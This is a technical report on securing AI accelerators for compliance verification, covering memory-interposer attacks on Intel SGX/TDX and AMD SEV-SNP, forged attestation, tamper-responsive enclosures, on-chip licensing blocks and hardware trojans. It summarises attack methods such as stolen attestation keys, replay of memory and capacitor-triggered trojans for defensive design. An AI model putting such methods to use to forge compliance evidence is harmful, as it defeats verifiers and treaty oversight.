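WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks from a team centred on Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observe memory traffic without changing it. WireTap's second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to DDR5, the newer type of server memory, at a similar cost.

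| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Control of SGX memory and Intel's provisioning key; forged AMD reports |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel certification key, used for both SGX and TDX; a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

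The Intel machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked had the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's attestation system rated it fully trustworthy. They could use the machine's certification key to sign false SGX or TDX reports for software running unprotected on any processor.

They also defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from an accelerator. They presented a genuine report from an accelerator in a different computer as if it came from their own, and used the forged processor report to hide the mismatch. This let them pass the check while running workloads without any protection. An operator could use the same weakness to show a verifier evidence of an approved training program while running another one.

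The same substitution could defeat a compliance device that is not securely paired with its accelerator. Swapping the device would be much easier if it were a plug-in card than if it were a chiplet inside the package.

### Why encrypting memory was not enough

Memory needs three kinds of protection against someone who can reach its wiring. Encryption keeps the contents secret. An integrity check detects altered data. A freshness check detects replay, in which an attacker puts back old data that was valid when the processor wrote it.

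Suppose a compliance device stores a count of training operations in outside memory. An operator who cannot read the count could still save its encrypted value early in a run and restore it later. The restored value would decrypt correctly and pass a simple integrity check because the device produced it. Only a freshness check would reveal that the count had gone backwards.

Another weakness of the encryption on current servers is that writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. An observer who sees enough repetitions can match encrypted values to their likely contents without breaking the cipher. According to comments from the WireTap researchers in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaks secrecy, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

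Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had all three protections. As *SecScale* (2024) explains, the processor kept a counter for each block of memory and used it in the encryption, so repeated data looked different each time. It also stored integrity codes alongside the data and arranged the counters in a tree, where each level was used to check the one below. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, so an attacker on the memory connection could not replace it with an old copy.

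The tree adds more overhead as memory grows. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts the limit on protected memory at 128 megabytes with the tree and 512 gigabytes on the server version without it. Chuang and colleagues give limits of 512 megabytes and one terabyte. In the design that Johnson and colleagues describe, each extra level of the tree covers eight times as much memory, so going from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes, a 4,096-fold increase, would take four more levels. Each level uses some memory and can add another memory read to an operation, although the processor can keep frequently used parts of the tree on the chip.

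Intel removed the tree from its server processors, which left only a small delay for encryption. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the new design had no integrity or replay protection against a hardware attacker, and that it kept data secret only from an attacker who saw the encrypted version once, not from one who watched it change. Intel first published their paper in March 2021, more than four years before the attacks.

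Intel (2025) recommends an optional integrity check on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The check adds less overhead than restoring the whole integrity tree, but it does not stop an attacker who only reads memory. Intel also acknowledges that the security company Fortanix reported a potential attack that replays old data.

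### Moving the memory inside the package

De Meulemeester names two principled remedies. One is stronger cryptography, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is memory integrated closely with the processor, which is inflexible and limited in size. AI accelerators already integrate their high-bandwidth memory this way, so an attacker has no slot in which to insert a cheap device. To reach the connections, the attacker would have to open the package, at a high risk of destroying an expensive accelerator and leaving visible damage.

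The 2025 results therefore provide little evidence about how hard it would be to attack a chiplet inside an accelerator package. They apply more directly to a retrofit, such as a network card or server-management module with its own external memory. Such a device could expose the same kind of connection, and its owner could work on it away from the data centre.

Storing a key inside the package is also not enough if the device uses the key elsewhere. Intel's root key was in the processor, but the software that used the certification key kept data in external memory, where the researchers could observe it. A compliance chiplet should do all its signing in memory on its own die.

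A compliance chiplet may need to protect only a small amount of memory. The 30-megabyte log in Petrie and Aarne's operation-counting scheme would fit within the 128 megabytes that Intel's older design protected with a full integrity tree, so the chiplet could probably use protections whose overhead Intel considered too high for general-purpose servers. Recording the accelerator's memory contents would take far more space, so the chiplet might have to store hashes of them instead.

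Other dies in the package could still threaten the chiplet. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes a design for packages with chiplets from untrusted suppliers, which puts the security circuits in the silicon base that connects the chiplets. Monitors in the base can stop one chiplet from leaking keys into shared memory or overwriting data that others depend on. In a package with a compliance chiplet, the untrusted die may be the accelerator itself, especially if its designer comes from a rival state.

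### What the vendors promised

Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new attack did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. It had already decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for the earlier attacks. AMD likewise announces no planned mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update, which changes some of a processor's internal instructions, could not repair the encryption engine.

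The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its buildings. For this reason, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential cloud services as joint products of the hardware vendor and the cloud operator. A compliance scheme could not accept the same limits, because the owner of the hardware may be the attacker. Anyone buying an existing security processor for such a scheme would need to check what protection its maker promises against the owner.

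Some users were already relying on protection that the vendors had not promised. Blockchain networks let strangers join with servers in unknown locations if the servers passed attestation. Phala, which runs such a network, moved away from SGX after WireTap and reported no evidence of a compromise. It also said that dstack, its software for protected virtual machines, was unaffected because it did not use SGX, but Chuang and colleagues defeated dstack through TDX.

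Much of the response in 2026 has focused on where a server is and who controls it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic and proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the permanent identity number of each processor it owns. A verifier checks the normal attestation report, then checks that the number in it matches the certificate. This adds about five milliseconds. Intel has released a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

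These certificates help a customer reject a server hosted on an attacker's premises. They would do little for a treaty verifier, because the organisation vouching for the server would be the operator under inspection. Sakurai explicitly assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance's scheme would suit a verifier better. Several independent organisations jointly maintain a registry of processors and their locations. Their evidence can include member visits and tamper-evident radio tags, and adding a processor requires a majority vote. Sakurai criticises the scheme's cost, but rival states might find it worth paying. A visit shows only where the server was that day, and the operator still has access after the inspectors leave, so the scheme would also need regular inspections or a sealed enclosure.

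### How one leaked key affects honest devices

*SGAxe* had already extracted an attestation key from an earlier generation of SGX and used it to make fake enclaves pass as genuine. The more devices share a stolen secret, the further the damage spreads.

Chuang and colleagues found an extreme case in Secret, a blockchain network whose members all held the same master key inside SGX enclaves. By attacking one member's server, they could obtain the key that protected the whole network. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) reports that Intel's earlier attestation scheme, EPID, used group signatures to protect privacy, although processors did not all have the same private key. The verifier learns that a processor in the group signed, but not which one, so it is harder to isolate a compromised processor while continuing to trust the others.

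If every device has its own key and certificate, all forgeries made with a stolen key carry that device's identity. A verifier can reject that identity without rejecting the rest of the fleet, and can look for signs of copying, such as one device reporting from two sites at once. If each accelerator had its own compliance chiplet, an operator would need 2,048 keys to forge reports from 2,048 declared accelerators.

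A company might need to extract fewer keys from confidential-computing servers, because one processor identity may cover several accelerators. With eight accelerators per server, it would need 256 extractions to cover 2,048 accelerators. If each extraction took one technician a day (an invented figure), ten technicians with reusable equipment could finish in about five weeks. A determined company could manage that, although it would have to trust more people to keep the secret.

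A more basic problem with revocation, the publishing of a list of keys that verifiers should no longer accept, is that someone has to know a key has leaked. The researchers reported their attacks to Intel and AMD, but a cheating operator would not. Once a method that is cheap and leaves no trace is public, a verifier may have to doubt every device of the affected model that has been in an operator's hands. Revoking all of those devices' keys would also stop honest operators from proving that they complied.

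Because a vendor may take time to process a revocation, Sakurai lets the organisation that issued a certificate withdraw it directly. The parties to a treaty could keep their own revocation list so that they did not depend on the chip's designer. They would also need rules for reinstating devices, or one party could use false accusations to discredit a rival's accelerators.

A device whose key has been stolen can sometimes recover by installing new firmware and getting a new key. AMD's processors derive these keys from a chain of hashes. The processor starts with a secret root value $s_{255}$ and calculates each earlier value as $s_{i-1}=H(s_i)$, where $H$ is a hash function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Firmware with security version $v$ gets a key derived from $s_v$. An attacker who steals a key from old firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer versions, so a verifier can require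 an update.

The scheme fails if the attacker gets the root value. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract it from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. They combined a flaw in the processor's permanent start-up code with missing write protection on its fuses, the one-time memory that holds the root value. The attack requires control over the host software and firmware, which an operator would normally have. AMD published a security notice about the start-up flaw in May 2026, but it cannot replace the permanent code in processors it has already sold.

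Updating does not fix the memory attacks either, since an attacker could extract the new key in the same way. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advise developers who use SGX to assume it will break again and to plan their recovery in advance. For a compliance scheme, that plan should include evidence that does not depend on the chip's key. For example, if a chiplet signed a report that its accelerator had been idle, the verifier could compare the report with an independent record of the server's power use.

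## Sealed cryptographic processors, and whether accelerators can be sealed too

Banks have long had to protect the keys in the equipment that checks cash-machine PINs, including from dishonest employees who may work beside it. For such customers IBM sells cryptographic processors inside a tamper-responsive shell, which erases the keys when it detects an intrusion. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues) reports that one of these, the IBM 4758, earned the first certificate at the highest level of the US government's security standard. A compliance chiplet would need similar protection, but around a much hotter machine with more parts that can fail.

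### What the shell detects

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes the security modules that preceded the 4758. The earliest were microprocessors in metal boxes, and opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys from memory. Attackers could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors and later filled the box with epoxy resin. Someone posing as a maintenance engineer could still scrape away the resin in a few minutes and attach a probe. IBM researchers then wound fine wire around the electronics before embedding them in resin, so that cutting the resin would also break the wire and erase the keys.

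In its 4758 plug-in card, IBM replaced the wire with a plastic sheet carrying four overlapping zigzag conductors. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so attempts to remove the resin are likely to damage the conductors. The card also has a temperature sensor, because memory chips colder than about −20°C can keep their contents for many minutes without power. X-rays cause similar problems, so the card has a radiation sensor too. Aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply reduce the electrical signals that might reveal a key to someone outside the card.

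The sensors have to distinguish tampering from ordinary faults. Weingart (1999), one of the card's designers, describes two sets of limits for voltage and temperature. The card resets if a reading leaves the normal operating range, but treats it as tampering only if the reading is in the range that could damage the card. A low battery triggers a warning, but a dead one counts as tampering because the sensors need it to work while the card is unplugged. A sealed accelerator with the same rule would erase its keys if it sat in a warehouse long enough for its battery to die.

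*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains that the card's tamper response runs entirely in hardware because software would be too slow and unreliable. The circuit clears a small battery-backed memory. It may not have enough power to erase the larger flash memory, so the card encrypts private data there and keeps the key in the battery-backed memory. A damaged card might still run its programs, but it could no longer prove its identity.

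Erasing the keys is enough for a bank, because the keys are what a thief wants. An accelerator without keys can still train a model. That may be acceptable for verification, since the accelerator can no longer sign reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any that miss one. For treaty enforcement, the response to tampering would have to disable the accelerator permanently. IBM's current cryptographic processor, the 4770, already destroys its secrets and permanently disables itself, according to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*.

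Petrie and Aarne discuss three ways to disable an accelerator. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage into the chip. This requires no change to the accelerator die, so it suits a retrofit. The designer could instead scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the die. A high voltage permanently closes these tiny switches, and the chip would work only while they had the right settings. The most experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns through critical parts. With any of these, a false alarm would destroy a healthy accelerator. If the yearly false alarm rate were one in a thousand, a hypothetical figure, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 accelerators a year.

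### What the highest certificate requires

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic products. A laboratory tests the product, and NIST lists the certificate. AMD's *Physical Security* and atsec (2019), one of the laboratories, summarise the physical requirements of the current version, FIPS 140-3.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
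| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering or enclosure |
| 3 | Detection and response at covers and doors; a strong enclosure or coating; identifiable seals; protection from direct probing; protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperature or voltage, or tests under them |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions; protection against deliberately induced faults |

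A Level 3 product might react only when someone opens its cover, while a Level 4 product must also react when someone drills through its casing. Level 4 also covers induced faults, which are brief disturbances, such as a voltage pulse, that can make a chip skip a security check.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that had reached Level 4, all from IBM and a company called Private Machines. The number with a current certificate may now be smaller. The IBM 4769's certificate, NIST's *Certificate #4079*, is on the historical list because it expired. The 4770's certificate, NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), had an expiry date of 21 September 2026. In early December 2026, NIST's list of 771 active certificates included no IBM coprocessor from this line. It included a new Private Machines product, the ENFORCER R2, but the list doesn't show levels. An expired certificate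 doesn't mean that anyone has broken the device, but a treaty body that required a current Level 4 certificate would have few products to choose from.

Nvidia's H100 has been on the same list since July 2026. This is little evidence that the accelerator could resist tampering by its owner, since a product can get a Level 1 certificate with no tamper protection.

A Level 4 certificate also doesn't establish how well a shell would resist attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the IBM or Private Machines devices they counted, but neither company publishes much about its defences, as is common in hardware security. A bank can accept that secrecy if it trusts the supplier, but a rival state would have to rely on a shell whose workings it could not examine, and might suspect that the supplier knew how to break into it.

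### How researchers got keys out of the IBM 4758

In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Clayton and Bond, extracted keys from an IBM 4758 in a simulated bank without opening the shell. They exploited a weakness in the Common Cryptographic Architecture, IBM's standard financial software for the card. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes the attack, which one dishonest insider could carry out alone. It needed a single ten-minute session with the card, then about two days of computation on a $995 circuit board, and it revealed the key a bank uses to calculate its customers' PINs.

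The software was supposed to prevent this by dividing control. When banks exchanged an important key, they split it into three parts, and three security officers each entered one. No officer could learn the whole key without the other two, but any of them could change the combined key by altering a single part, and that was enough to start the attack.

A second weakness made the computation practical by letting a user of the software generate large numbers of related keys, any of which would work for the attack. The researchers' board would have needed an average of 34.6 years to find one particular key by trial and error, but it could search for 16,384 keys at once, which cut the typical search to about a day. The attack needed two searches, which together took about 27 hours in one full trial and 32 hours in the other.

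IBM warned its customers in November 2001 and released corrected software in February 2002. While analysing the attack, IBM also found that its code did not enforce a restriction in its specification, so part of the researchers' work had been unnecessary. Clayton and Bond doubted that existing methods of analysis could find such combinations of design and programming mistakes, and argued for carrying out theoretical attacks in practice.

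As of November 2001, the University of Cambridge's page listed no known attack on the card's physical protection, but the software inside released the keys in response to permitted commands. A guarantee processor would also need commands for installing updates, accepting licences, exchanging keys and reporting results. Baker and colleagues' proposal that several parties approve any enforcement action resembles the banks' use of three officers, so testers should check whether one party could alter a joint decision without the others. They should also check the logs, because Clayton and Bond found that banks audited commands to the security module poorly, even though they recorded almost everything else their staff did.

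### Seals, meshes and enclosures that generate a key

A verifier that only needs to discover tampering later could use something simpler than IBM's shell. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. They suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. A seal is a tag, wire or label that should show damage if someone opens the enclosure, and its unique markings are meant to stop an attacker from replacing it.

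Seals have a poor record against skilled attackers. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing seals and defeated many of them with simple tools, including types used on nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but doubt that an operator could break the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

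The number of inspections needed depends on how often an inspector recognises a tampered seal. Inspectors who never miss one need fewer than 150 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that altered 2,048 of 100,000 accelerators. If they recognise only one tampered seal in ten, they need about 1,460. A weak seal can therefore still help to protect a large fleet, but it requires many more inspections.

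A conductive mesh like IBM's reacts during an attack. Its circuit measures the conductors' resistance or capacitance (how much charge they store), which changes if a conductor is cut or displaced. The mesh needs constant power, and larger enclosures have more surface where an attacker might find a gap. Petrie and Aarne would use several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker could not succeed by disabling just one.

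Radio sensing could protect the space inside the enclosure. A transmitter fills it with radio waves, and a receiver measures how they reflect from the contents. Inserting a tool changes the reflections. Researchers have so far used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite, so its response to glass or plastic tools is unknown. Fans and flowing coolant might also disturb the signal in a server.

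Another type of enclosure generates a key from small manufacturing differences in the conductors of its mesh, which make each mesh unique. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a circuit that measures the resulting differences in capacitance and converts them into the key, which it uses to decrypt the device's other secrets. A mesh used this way is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Drilling into it changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring the idea because it would protect a device even when switched off and could make batteries unnecessary.

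Heat, humidity and age also change the measurements, so the circuit has to correct small errors, or an honest owner would lose the key on a warm day. An attacker can exploit this tolerance. If the circuit can correct ten wrong readings out of 128, for example, an attacker who disturbs only five will not destroy the key. This would be a particular problem around an accelerator, whose temperature can change sharply as its workload starts and stops.

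PUFs also leave a gap in protection while the device is running. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond in milliseconds. While in use, the key also passes through wires and registers that an attacker with advanced equipment might read. Petrie and Aarne suggest designing the enclosure so that an attacker would have to destroy the PUF before reaching those parts. Active sensing could protect the device while it is powered on, but the enclosure would then need both systems.

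### Removing 1,200 watts of heat

Even the 4758, which used a 486, an older personal-computer processor, was limited by heat. Dyer and colleagues report that its sealed packaging made heat hard to remove, which restricted how fast the components inside could run. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. At that power, the 72 accelerators in a full rack would produce about 86 kilowatts, not counting the host processors and switches.

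A protective layer directly on the chip would have to be extremely thin. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

$$\Delta T=\frac{Pt}{kA}$$

where $P$ is the heat passing through it, $t$ its thickness, $k$ its thermal conductivity and $A$ its area. Suppose 1,200 watts leave evenly through 16 square centimetres. A tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic, which conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would make the chip about 375°C hotter. Even a hundredth of a millimetre would add nearly 40°C. Copper of the first thickness would add only about 0.2°C, but the conductors of a mesh need insulation between them. IBM's plastic sheet and resin therefore could not simply go between an accelerator and its cooling plate.

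The alternative is to seal the cooling plate inside with the chip, so heat has to leave through the enclosure wall. Most data centres cool accelerators with air, so the wall would need openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape.

Liquid cooling offers a neater solution. Some recent systems, including the NVL72, already pump liquid through plates on the chips. The pipes could pass through the enclosure wall behind a similar protective layer. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second circuit at the wall, so that no liquid flows in or out. That would leave fewer openings to guard, but a technician could not repair any pumps or joints inside without breaking the seal.

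### Repairing a sealed unit of 72

An owner can discard a sealed card when it fails, but discarding a rack of 72 accelerators because of one bad component would be far more expensive. The number of faults therefore matters, and Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough estimate of it.

Hardware caused 78 per cent of the run's unexpected interruptions. Applying that share to all 466 interruptions gives 363, which is an upper limit for the run because the 466 include planned interruptions. Across 16,000 accelerators, that is 0.023 per accelerator in 54 days, or about 0.15 a year. At that rate, a sealed unit of 72 accelerators would have about 11 hardware interruptions a year.

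Some faults would not require opening the unit, because they clear after a restart or affect cables or equipment that could stay outside the enclosure. The estimate comes from an older type of accelerator in a different kind of server, and it leaves out faults that did not interrupt the run. The run's totals do not show how many interruptions would require opening the unit. Assuming one in ten would, each unit would need opening about 1.1 times a year. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 1,390 units and about 1,530 openings a year, or four a day. An inspector would have to attend each opening or examine the unit afterwards.

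Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would avoid some of these visits. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace regions that fail. At the same assumed rate, a unit would lose between five and six accelerators over five years, and nine spares would be enough for about 19 units in 20. If the spares sat idle until needed, the owner would have to buy 12.5 per cent more accelerators, well above the 5 per cent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate under ordinary regulation. Spares also would not help when a pump or power supply fails.

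How accelerators are networked affects whether spares are practical. In an NVL72, every accelerator connects through central switches, so the rest can keep communicating if one fails. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, where one failed device complicates the routes between others.

If each accelerator had its own enclosure, the owner could discard failed units individually. On the same assumptions, about 1.5 per cent of the fleet would fail each year, and no repair would expose a working accelerator. An attacker would also have to defeat one enclosure per accelerator. But the manufacturer would have to fit each enclosure closely around a particular accelerator and its cooling. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, especially if they match standard trays or racks.

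### Spreading the lock through the accelerator

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes a design that doesn't depend on keeping the attacker out. The designer would place thousands of small security blocks throughout the accelerator die. Each would disable a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or directing data, in the absence of a recent licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

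Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. It generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into its circuit, then increases its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. An owner cannot reuse an old licence because each licence matches one random number. Since checking a signature requires only the public key, the block stores no secret for an attacker to extract.

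The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block, which covers four transistors per gate and leaves some room for the other parts. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Using many blocks helps against attacks that have to succeed on each block separately. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of disabling any one block, the chance of disabling all of 1,000 blocks would be about 1 in 23,000. Physical editing would be slow, because most common tools for altering finished circuits are too coarse for the small features of modern accelerators. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A mistake in the blocks' shared design or theft of the authority's private key could defeat all of them at once. Petrie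 therefore recommends mixing several designs, some of which use different cryptography or none at all, and requiring several parties to approve licences.

Petrie's evaluation consists of calculations and tables that match possible attacks with countermeasures. It includes no prototype or experimental attack. Petrie mainly considers a secret, non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That attacker could spend up to $100,000 per chip, and nobody has measured whether defeating the blocks would cost more. Petrie treats resistance to a state that openly attacks its own accelerators as a more ambitious goal.

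The off-switch would also do only part of a compliance chiplet's job. It limits how much an accelerator can do but doesn't record what the accelerator did, although Petrie suggests that later versions could keep a signed log. It also doesn't protect the data on the circuit board. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so restarting after a fault that cuts the power would require new licences. To obtain them, the chip would have to send out random numbers, which the operator of an isolated data centre might refuse to allow. Petrie estimates that these would total about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would send 160 kilobytes.

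The scheme depends on the accelerator's designer. Petrie acknowledges that adding the blocks would take substantial work from the leading designers and could complicate the physical layout, and that faulty blocks might stop legitimate work. The blocks cannot be added to existing accelerators. A guarantee processor on the data path could treat the accelerator as a black box, but the off-switch works only if every useful route through the die passes through several blocks. An auditor from a rival state would have to examine the entire accelerator's layout to confirm this, and the designer has strong commercial reasons to keep that layout secret.

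## Where a hardware trojan could enter a chip before or during manufacture

An enclosure cannot protect against a trojan already in the chip. NIST's white paper on collusion, published in June 2025, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to disposal. An attacker can add a trojan circuit in only three of them: design, integration (when the designer combines its own circuits with purchased ones) and manufacture. NIST also treats testing as critical, because a corrupt tester could let altered chips through.

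### Bought-in blocks, design software and insiders

A company that buys a circuit block receives a description of what the block should do and the block itself, often as a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a trojan can be inserted at this stage. NIST cites two teams that added trojans to netlists. Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues used a tool that inserts them automatically and in large numbers (*Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing*, 2021).

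A dishonest vendor can build the trojan into the block from the start and choose a trigger that the buyer's tests are very unlikely to produce. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, for example, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

An insider at the design company or a compromised design program could insert a trojan into the company's own circuits. Even late in the process, when software arranges the gates and wires on the chip, the insider still has the netlist with the names that engineers gave to the signals. A text search might be enough to find the wires that carry a compliance chiplet's operation count. An attacker at the foundry sees only the shapes in the chip's layout, without the signal names.

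### The file sent to the foundry

The foundry receives a layout file that describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker would have to add very little to this file. They put a trojan into a small open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The trojan let an ordinary program gain the operating system's privileges.

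Trojans with complex triggers often count events with digital logic, which can take dozens of gates. A2 instead uses a capacitor, a component that stores electrical charge. Whenever a chosen wire changes value, a little charge flows into the capacitor, then gradually leaks away. Ordinary programs change the wire's value so rarely that the capacitor stays almost empty. A program written to activate the trojan can change it fast enough to push the capacitor's voltage past a threshold, and the trojan then switches on the privileges. When the program stops, the charge leaks away and the trigger resets.

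The trigger needed only one added gate, and the trojan occupied less than 0.08 per cent of the chip. A digital version of the same attack required 91 cells, the standard units of a chip layout. Layouts normally leave 30 to 40 per cent of the area free for wiring, so finding space was easy. The trojan worked in all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five benchmark programs run over the same temperature range never triggered it.

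A functional test would find A2 only if it happened to switch the right wire on and off fast enough for long enough. Checking the designer's code would reveal nothing, because the code was never altered. Power measurements were no more useful, because Yang and colleagues estimated that the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor's consumption varied by several thousand microwatts from one program to another. The trojan also delayed the signal on the chosen wire by only about 1.2 picoseconds, in a processor with a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds.

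The experiment was easier than a real attack at a foundry because Yang and colleagues had laid out the processor themselves and knew what each wire did. A foundry employee would have to reconstruct the netlist from the layout and work out which parts mattered. Existing tools can reconstruct the netlist, and a public specification makes it easier to identify the important parts. This is a drawback of an open-source compliance chiplet, since the plans that let rival states review the chip would also help an attacker at the foundry find the count and the signing key.

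### The fabrication process

Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a trojan, first presented in 2013, that changes only the dopants in the design's existing transistors and adds no gates or wires. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes the researchers' explanation that the circuit looks legitimate on every wiring layer, so it resists both optical inspection and comparison with a trusted chip.

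The change effectively fixes a transistor's input at 0 or 1. Becker and colleagues tried it on Intel's design for a random-number generator and on part of an encryption circuit built to resist power analysis. The random-number generator matters more for a compliance chiplet that creates its own signing key. If some of the generator's internal bits never change, its output can still look random to a tester, but an attacker who knows which bits are fixed has far fewer possible keys to try.

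Yang and colleagues point out that dopant trojans can use only the circuits already on the chip, which makes a sophisticated trigger difficult to build. A trojan without such a trigger is more likely to be found during functional testing, a weakness that A2 avoids.

Dopant-level trojans are also easier to detect than Becker and colleagues assumed. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam could distinguish the dopant types in a test chip made for the study. An inspector would have to strip a chip down to its transistors to do this, so the method works only on samples that won't be used afterwards.

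### Two disputed cases

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods announced a backdoor in the Actel ProASIC3, a chip whose circuit the customer configures after manufacture. Its users included makers of military and industrial equipment. Becker and colleagues nonetheless wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice.

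Skorobogatov and Woods found undocumented functions in the chip's test port. The functions were in the silicon, so no update could remove them. A secret key unlocked them, and the researchers extracted it in a day. They reported that the same key worked in all chips from four product families. Anyone with the key and physical access to a chip could disable its security, copy the customer's design or reprogram it.

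Many news reports described this as a Chinese backdoor in an American military chip. An earlier letter to government officials from the Cambridge researcher Skorobogatov had encouraged that reading by calling the chip "manufactured in China" and the backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever saying that China inserted the backdoor, and adds that Microsemi, which had taken over Actel, confirmed that it was the factory's test interface.

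Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes another researcher who thought the functions might have come with a test block that Actel had bought from an outside supplier. The researcher thought it very unlikely that a foundry had added anything so complex. A foundry could much more easily switch a disabled function back on.

Microsemi disputed the danger, saying that the test facility was disabled in every shipped device, that nobody could enter it without the customer's passcode, and that the highest security setting blocked it completely. The researchers replied that full protection depended on a special fuse that Microsemi did not tell customers about, and that an attacker could extract the passcode and defeat the highest setting. SecurityWeek pointed out that Microsemi's account did not make clear what kind of device the researchers had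 tested.

Both sides agree that the test functions exist but disagree about how well the chip protected them. No public evidence shows that anyone added them for spying, or that the foundry added them at all. An innocent explanation would make little practical difference for a compliance chiplet, because an operator who discovered a forgotten test function could use it to change the count. The verifier also could not tell whether the designer had left it there by mistake.

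The other case concerns circuit boards. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing unnamed officials and company insiders, reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for tiny extra chips to be added to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Bloomberg said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. That December, Supermicro announced that an outside investigator had found no malicious hardware on its boards.

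Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly shown one of the alleged chips. The attack is technically plausible, but the public record does not establish that it happened.

### Reviewing the design

Nobody can patch a trojan out of finished silicon, so the design review is the last cheap chance to remove one. An open design lets each party to an agreement run its own checks with its own software. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing.

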